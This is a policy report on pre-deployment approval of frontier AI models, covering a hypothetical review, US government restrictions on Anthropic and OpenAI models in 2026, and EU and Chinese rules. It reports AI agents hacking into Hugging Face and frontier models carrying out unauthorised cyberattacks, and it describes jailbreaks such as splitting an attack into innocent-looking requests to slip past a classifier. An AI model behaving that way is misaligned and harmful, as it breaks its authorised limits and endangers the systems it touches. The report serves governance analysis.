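# Pre-deployment approval of frontier AI models: what a lawful and public procedure would have to specify

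## What is an admission gate for an AI model?

An admission gate is a procedure that an artificial intelligence (AI) model must pass before its developer may deploy it, or before particular users may access it. Other industries have worked this way for decades. In the United States, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. Writers on AI policy call such a procedure licensing, pre-deployment approval or approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a plan for AI rules modelled on aircraft certification, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its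 safety.

### Models, releases and thresholds

The debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses almost the same description, "particularly capable general-purpose AI". An influential earlier definition, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) in *Frontier AI Regulation*, covers only highly capable models that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of their proposed rules would apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They also conceded that their wording was too loose for a statute, so a law needs its own test of which models it covers.

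Deployment means making a model available for use, and its forms differ in how much the developer can later undo. In a public release through a chatbot or programming interface, the model stays on servers the developer controls, so the developer can alter or withdraw it. In limited access, only named or vetted users can use the model, often with fewer safeguards than the public version has. In internal deployment, the company that built the model uses it in its own work. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters. Anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that developers often use models in-house and test them with crowdworkers before launch, so a gate that applies only at public launch comes after some of the risk has begun.

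Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from being misused or from acting outside its instructions, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, or checks on who the user is. A capability threshold is the level of ability in one dangerous field, such as cyberattack, at which a stated duty or restriction begins. Developers already apply thresholds to themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy that allows the company to deploy a model if its abilities are far enough below the thresholds, or if it has crossed one and the company has put stricter safeguards in place. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then share their decision with the board and a separate trust. This process has the form of an admission gate in which the company judges its own application.

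Whether testers find that a model has crossed a threshold depends partly on how hard they try to bring out the most it can do. In this work, called elicitation, they reword requests, supply software tools, allow many attempts, or train the model further so that it stops refusing. If they make little effort, the model gets a lower score than a determined user could get from it a week after release.

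Test scores alone do not settle whether a release is safe, so a safety case supplements them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is, in the standard definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites, "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The operating environment matters a good deal for AI. An argument that a chatbot is safe because classifiers screen its answers does not support publishing the same model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can switch the classifiers off. In older safety-critical industries, the safety case is also maintained from early development to decommissioning.

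### How a gate differs from other controls

Bills on AI safety tend to mix several instruments, and press reports sometimes call them all "oversight". Anderljung and colleagues drew the main distinction, between a supervisory authority, which penalises non-compliance after the fact, and a licensing authority, which must give permission first. The practical test is whether the developer may release the model if no official has made a decision; under an admission gate, it may not. The bills in the table below come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of what the next US Congress may take up. The approval requirement in the first row comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

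| Instrument | What the developer must do | Does release wait for a decision? | A US bill of 2026 with this element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission gate | Obtain approval | Yes | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Disclosure duty | Publish or report information | No | FRONTIER Act (incident reports) |
| Audit | Let an independent party examine its practices | No | FRONTIER Act (independent audits) |
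| Recall or suspension power | Stop when ordered | No | FRONTIER Act (emergency orders) |
| Liability | Pay for harm | No | AI Agent Accountability Act |

The suspension power comes closest to a gate, because an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could in principle come before a launch. But the government would carry the burden of proof, since the Secretary of Commerce would first have to find that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". At a gate, the developer has to make the case for release, and the model stays unreleased if the regulator is silent or in doubt. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would put a still heavier burden on the government by requiring it to persuade a federal judge.

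A mandatory evaluation is an admission gate only if the evaluator can refuse a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) marked up a federal proposal that lacks this power. The proposal would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block deployment, and the developer could ship if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute argues that such a requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. However, even a well-staffed CAISI could only make developers wait for a test.

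Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, falls short of an admission gate because it lets developers choose whether to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under section 3(c), the order's deployment provisions cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts "approval, licensing or filing requirements" under one heading, which can blur the distinction between a gate and a weaker requirement, since a duty to file papers does not block a release unless someone may reject them.

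An approval procedure with a deadline is still a gate if the regulator can refuse before the deadline. Salvador gives the example of the American drug law of 1938, which Congress passed after a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. The law required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and also required trials of effectiveness.

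### One model, from trigger to return

Suppose that a company, Larkfield, plans a model called Heron. Both are invented, and so are the law and the figures that follow.

The law covers every model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Heron will take three times that, so Larkfield knows before training starts that it will need a determination, the formal outcome of a review. In this example the duty begins at deployment. Salvador's plan would start earlier, with the regulator authorising the training run. During training, the regulator would draw up a list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer would then know what it had to prove long before it had a product to sell.

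After training Heron, Larkfield submits a safety case and its own test results. It asks to deploy Heron as a public chatbot and in a less restricted version for vetted security firms, but does not ask to publish the weights. The authority confirms that the file is complete, and a 30-day clock starts.

The evaluator, the body that tests the model, receives Heron without its safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and with them, to measure what a customer could get out of it. After ten days of elicitation, the model without safeguards has broken into 14 of 20 simulated company networks, above the threshold of 10. It stays below the threshold for biological weapons. With safeguards, the model refuses most attack requests, but testers get past the classifier about once in eight attempts by splitting an attack into innocent-looking pieces.

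On day 27 the deciding authority, which in this example is separate from the evaluator, issues its decision. It finds the safety case adequate for the security firms but inadequate for the public, and admits Heron with conditions. Vetted firms may have access at once if Larkfield logs their use. The chatbot may launch once a retest shows that the classifier catches split requests. In its written reasons, the authority refers to the threshold, the test and the weak point in Larkfield's argument.

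Larkfield appeals, arguing that three of the 14 break-ins should not count because the testers had left passwords where Heron could find them. A review body that took no part in the decision agrees. The remaining 11 break-ins are still above the threshold, so the determination stands and the evaluator corrects its report.

Larkfield repairs the classifier, passes the retest and launches. Five months later a user publishes a new way to bypass it. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers repeat their risk assessments when significant new information about a deployed model comes to light, as it has here. The authority suspends the public version, leaves the security firms' access in place, and names the condition that has failed. Larkfield can return Heron to public use without a new application once it has fixed that fault and passed a test for it.

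### What makes a gate legitimate

Legitimacy here is a property of the procedure, so a lawful and open authority may still admit a model that turns out to be dangerous, and an official acting arbitrarily may happen to stop one. A legitimate procedure meets six conditions. A law must give the authority the power to refuse a model. The rules must be public before they take effect, so that a developer can work out whether they apply to its model and what it will have to show. The authority must give written reasons for each decision and make it within a fixed time. It must treat similar cases the same way, whichever company is applying and whichever customer wants access. Someone other than the original decision-maker must be able to overturn the decision.

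An admission gate needs a basis in law, the condition that public debate most easily overlooks. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat a licensing scheme and concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation. This is partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political weight. OpenAI, one of the companies that would have to apply for approval, supports the wider principles. Its blueprint for a federal framework asks for decisions through representative government, with independent oversight and the rule of law. Section 5(c) of Executive Order 14409, however, provides that the order creates no right that anyone, including a developer, can enforce against the government.

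The most compact test comes from Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant. She published it in August 2026, after a summer in which the government had, among other steps, shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and as the White House was preparing to keep its review framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle. What she wants to know is whether it will run as a governance process or as a reservation of discretion. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions:

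1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a determination is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

The obvious objection is that a published test of cyberattack skills could help attackers or let developers train to the test. De Mooy answers by pointing to export controls. For decades the US government published the thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell where they stood relative to the thresholds without seeing how officials measured them. The comparison is persuasive but limited, because a key length is a simple number and nobody has an equally simple number for skill at breaking into networks.

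None of the five questions is specifically about legal authority. De Mooy raises it under the second, where a government that wants to hold a model past the deadline must invoke a defined legal power. She concludes that legitimacy depends on how transparently authority is exercised, not on how much of it the government has. That seems to overstate the importance of transparency. If Mark and Scher are right, an agency could publish answers to all five questions and still lose in court because Congress never gave it the power to refuse.

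### From the licensing proposals of 2023 to the bills of 2026

The idea of licensing AI models is older than the models now in dispute. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper with 24 authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, treated a licence as the strictest of several ways to enforce safety standards. A deployment licence would resemble drug approval. A development licence might also be needed, because thieves can steal a model before launch and a company can use it internally. The paper's precedents for licensing development were experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens. It considered licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and said that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

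Salvador described a detailed approval process in 2024 and named the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the public supporters of approval regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlined a gradual approach in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval before starting a run.

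Anderljung and colleagues wrote that models at the time did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. By December 2026, the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* was describing frontier models that had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. This is relevant to the first of the 2023 conditions, evidence of possible large-scale harm. It is much less helpful in settling the second, whether audits, incident reports and emergency powers would be enough without a licence.

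American politicians have not settled the question either. Tech Policy Press reported that some administration officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI" before a draft order in May, but the order the president signed in June ruled that out. In September, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. The Sanders–Casar bill went further and would require federal approval before any advanced system could be deployed. By December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas might reach a final law.

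## What happened when the US government restricted models in 2026?

In June 2026, with no licensing law in force, the executive branch restricted the newest models of two companies within two weeks. It stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a binding order three days after their launch, and OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from the public at its request. Both cases came less than a month after President Trump signed an order describing federal review of new models as voluntary.

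### From Mythos Preview to the June order

Events began in early April 2026, when Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The company argued that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly and gave selected partners access in phases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, independent groups and companies confirmed some of the risks, and the government saw both opportunities and threats for its own cybersecurity.

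Trump was due to sign the first draft of a response with technology executives present, but he called off the signing on Thursday 21 May. Under the draft, which leaked and which Gizmodo obtained, companies could have voluntarily given the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before wider release. Tech Jacks Solutions, which gives the date of the cancellation, describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but the leaked text does not support that.

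### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Section 3, which contains all its deployment provisions, gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build a testing process and a framework for working with developers. These were the Treasury and two departments that were to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

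Section 3(a) requires officials to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn the threshold or its own model's score. Under the Federal Register text, only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

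Section 3(b) covers the framework. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The government and the developer then work together to select the "trusted partners" who will have early access. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although some press summaries say they come before public release. The order does not limit how long the partner stage may last before public release.

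Section 2 helps explain why there is a partner stage. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The aim is to let defenders find and fix holes in their systems before attackers have an equally powerful tool.

Section 3(c), the bar on mandatory licensing, limits only the authority that officials can draw from section 3 itself. It does not affect the powers that departments hold under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing. A developer could not have sued under section 3(c) either, because section 5(c) rules out any enforceable rights.

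### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic says that in the weeks before launch it worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government's model-testing body) and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. According to The Decoder, The Information reported that US authorities raised no objection when the company announced the release.

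However, officials had expectations of this launch. Several sources told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the government had made clear to Anthropic that it would be the first test case for the new executive order. The order was then a week old, and the framework for carrying it out was not due for more than seven weeks.

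A report from Amazon triggered the restrictions. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to press reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

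Anthropic and the administration then held calls. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that officials gave the company 90 minutes to pull the model and had never mentioned a national security threat before. A source close to the company gave Fox Business the same figure, so both accounts come from Anthropic's side. The written order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the restriction in a letter under export-control law. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or transfer it to a foreign national within the United States, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did so without one. The restriction applied to users abroad, non-citizens living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of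 such controls to AI models, and to access to them, unprecedented.

The order did not cover American citizens, but they also lost access that night. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons: the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, though older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. The lack of lead time contributed as much to the shutdown for Americans as the order's scope did.

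#### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons, which were not entirely consistent. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (12 June 2026) that the jailbreak had alarmed the government, which had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

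Lutnick's letter instead emphasized the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on exports that foreign military intelligence could use (reprinted in News Times, 2026). The two reports may be describing the same passage. Semafor added that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

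A ban on use by foreign nationals addresses the fear of foreign militaries better than it addresses the jailbreak. An American criminal could have used the same technique, and the order would not have stopped him if Anthropic had been able to keep its American users online.

The government also complained about Anthropic's behavior. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after he refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision. The official who spoke to Fox Business called the company reckless. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that on the first call the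 government gave no details and only demanded that it take the model down. Both sides may be partly right. Politico reported that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, which is consistent with his being willing to fix the model but seeing no reason to withdraw it.

#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers no new abilities. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a technique that "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix any flaws. After two more weeks of testing, the company reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Fox Business had reported a much more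 serious workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos.

Anthropic's account is more specific than the officials' because it names the models the company compared. Officials made their claims mostly anonymously and without technical detail. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the report that the government's testers at CAISI agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" also comes from Anthropic's post.

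Anthropic's second argument was that if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, the government could recall every frontier model on the market. The company suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted this done under a statute, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

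#### Suspicions about the motive

Some observers doubted that the jailbreak was the real reason for the June order. The government had been in conflict with Anthropic since February, when the company refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that Anthropic is challenging in court. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute.

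Others thought that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it. This criticism has some merit, because Anthropic had spent two months publicly warning that Mythos was dangerous, but it does not explain why the government objected three days after the launch instead of before it.

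Outsiders have little evidence for judging the motive. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the action had gone through no interagency review and had needed none (S&P Global, 2026). Congress had started asking questions within a week of the order. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, described action against a single model as what appeared to be a significant new use of export controls, with consequences for the rest of the industry.

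On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after the company trained a new classifier against the jailbreak, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

### GPT-5.6 and the list of approved customers

On the day Mythos 5 partially returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, a family of three models whose top model is called Sol. OpenAI had planned an open launch but instead offered a limited preview to a small group of partners, which it said it did at the government's request.

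The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to The Information's account of an internal memo and staff meeting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. After OpenAI shared its plan with senior officials, Lutnick called Altman and warned him against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies.

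In public, OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, as a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing names with the government is different from needing its approval for each one, and the difference matters because an official who can remove a customer from the list is deciding who may use the product. Altman's public comment supports the reading that approval was required. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

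OpenAI therefore objected much more to the selection of users and the precedent than to testing. It warned, in a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, that this level of government access and oversight should not become a permanent standard because it would keep advanced tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and international partners. OpenAI said it had agreed because the limited preview looked like the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, and because it wanted to help the administration develop a repeatable process. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, and the broad release followed on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

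The arrangement went further than the executive order's text in two ways. Section 3(b) has the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, but Altman described the government approving each one. The order also does not provide for official clearance of a public launch.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework that OpenAI hoped would bring a repeatable process had been ready by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), officials went through the final version on 4 August at a staff-level meeting with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

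The public could not read the framework, and those companies could read it only in the room. Attendees were not allowed to scan or photograph it, so they have had to work largely from memory. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), which reported the framework's completion, the official said the White House did not feel bound to share a document widely just because it was unclassified.

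Outsiders learned about the contents from people who attended or were briefed, mainly through two Axios reports, *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August and *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

| Point | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, as Axios' sources describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
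| Open-weights models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review before release, with limited staff access, secure storage and detailed logs |
| Officials involved | NSA director designates covered models after consultation | Officials from several agencies take part in the review |
| Trusted partners | Government and developer select them together | Unclear who qualifies, or whether foreign governments can |
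| Public reports of incidents | No provision | No process |

The definition of a covered model seems to have become vaguer between the order and the framework. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies, "you know when you're making a new frontier model, you know what I mean". A large laboratory that talks to officials every week can probably work with a definition like that, but a smaller company can't, and smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview meetings. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right wrote to the White House in September asking for the framework to be published. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies and leaves everyone else to work without knowing the rules.

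The gap on incidents became more awkward over the summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The White House said only that it was still working with industry on implementation.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and by early December there were no reports of its publication or of a complete leak. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies had also signed the one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as an apparent move in the opposite direction from the June order, towards what the president called "self-policing". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord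 on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. None of these dates is tied to the release of a model.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes a full case for calling the arrangement a licensing regime. He accepts that no single step created one, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and Conner believes it had that in mind. He worries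 mainly about abuse. Without public rules, an administration could, for example, secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. He also allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

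The administration says the review is voluntary. Section 3(c) supports this, and Axios credits Sacks with keeping the order from creating a licensing regime, which he thought the biggest laboratories would capture. A White House spokesperson, asked about GPT-5.6, described collaborating with the laboratories on "shared approaches". But during the Fable dispute, another official told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would need to go through the government before release, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary review.

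The word "licensing" was accurate for Anthropic's two models from 12 to 30 June, since Lutnick's letter required the company to apply for a licence. It is harder to say whether the word fits GPT-5.6. OpenAI faced no formal approval requirement, but it knew that the Commerce Department could send it a letter like the one Anthropic received, and that the letter might take effect within hours. A developer in that position is free to refuse but can't know what the consequences will be.

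Two cases in one month are weak evidence that a regime exists, especially since one began with a specific complaint from another company. The evidence would be clearer if a developer had refused a government request and released a powerful model anyway. Fable 5 is the closest example. Officials say they asked Anthropic to pause, Anthropic kept the model online, and the Commerce letter followed.

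## What do laws now in force require before release?

Among laws written specifically for AI, only China's requires a developer to get an official's acceptance before opening a chatbot to the public, and its tests mostly concern what the chatbot says. The European Union has stronger powers over dangerous capabilities, but a developer can release a model before regulators use them. California requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but leaves the release decision to them. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but developers there won't have to publish a safety framework until a year later.

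### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds a set amount, or if the European Commission designates it. The duties for this class fall on the provider, usually the developer, when it places the model on the EU market.

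The provider's first duty, under Article 52, is to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the test or the provider learns that it will. According to recital 112, providers can know this before training ends because they book computing power well in advance. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply and the model stays on a public list. The release can go ahead either way, because at this stage the Commission decides only how to classify the model.

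Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask for it. Under Article 54, a company from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market.

Article 55 contains the main safety duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the infrastructure it runs on. Article 55 sets no deadline for finishing the evaluation. Recital 114 calls for evaluation "in particular" before the first market release, but a recital only helps to interpret a law and creates no duty by itself.

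#### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a more exact timetable. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, and those that don't must show it by other adequate means.

Signatories write a safety and security framework, which sets out how they will test a model and what level of risk they will accept. It must address four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. They then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

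The companies also write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, how large their safety margins are, and under what foreseeable conditions their reasoning would no longer hold. The report is similar to a safety case, but nobody has to accept it. The AI Office should have it by the time the model reaches the market. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later, so officials may not see the complete argument until three weeks after the public has started using the model.

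Signatories to the Code promise to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company decides this itself, much as Anthropic does under its own policy. The public sees less than the AI Office, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

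#### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to judge compliance when the company's documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

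Article 93 then lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. For a restriction or recall, the Article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, which is the general test for all these requests. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises from that dialogue binding.

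Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently ignores a requested measure, withholds access or breaches its duties. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU courts.

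Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the Commission can already order something very similar to what Lutnick ordered in June 2026, though it would act under a statute written for that purpose and after more steps.

This is still not prior approval, because a provider that has notified the Commission and prepared its report may launch without waiting for a reply. EU legislators included a pre-market check in the same Act for high-risk AI systems, but not for general-purpose models. Once the high-risk rules apply, they will require a conformity assessment before sale, and for some biometric systems an outside body will have to carry it out.

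It is less clear whether the Commission could use Article 93 to stop a launch before it happens. Notification may alert the Commission months before launch, and an order to "restrict" market access would make sense then as well as afterward. But under Article 2(8), the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market, and a developer would cite that exclusion.

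### China

China's filing duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

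The older rules that Article 17 refers to let a provider submit the algorithm filing up to ten working days after the service starts. In practice, regulators have created a separate, more demanding filing for generative models and treated it as a condition of public release. The provider assesses its own service, or hires someone to do it, and sends the results, along with its blocked keywords and test questions, to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provincial office tests the service and passes the filing to the national administration, which can decline to accept it. An app that only calls a model already on file goes through a simpler registration.

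A provider that breaks the rules faces penalties under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. If those laws contain no suitable penalty, Article 21 allows regulators to issue warnings, order corrections and, if the provider refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service.

#### The numbers in the national standard

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the current test requirements. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the filing process. Its drafters included state research bodies, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies that must pass the tests, among them Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek.

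| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 checked by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |
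| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

A provider may not collect data from a source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must also update its test questions at least once a month and keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update every week.

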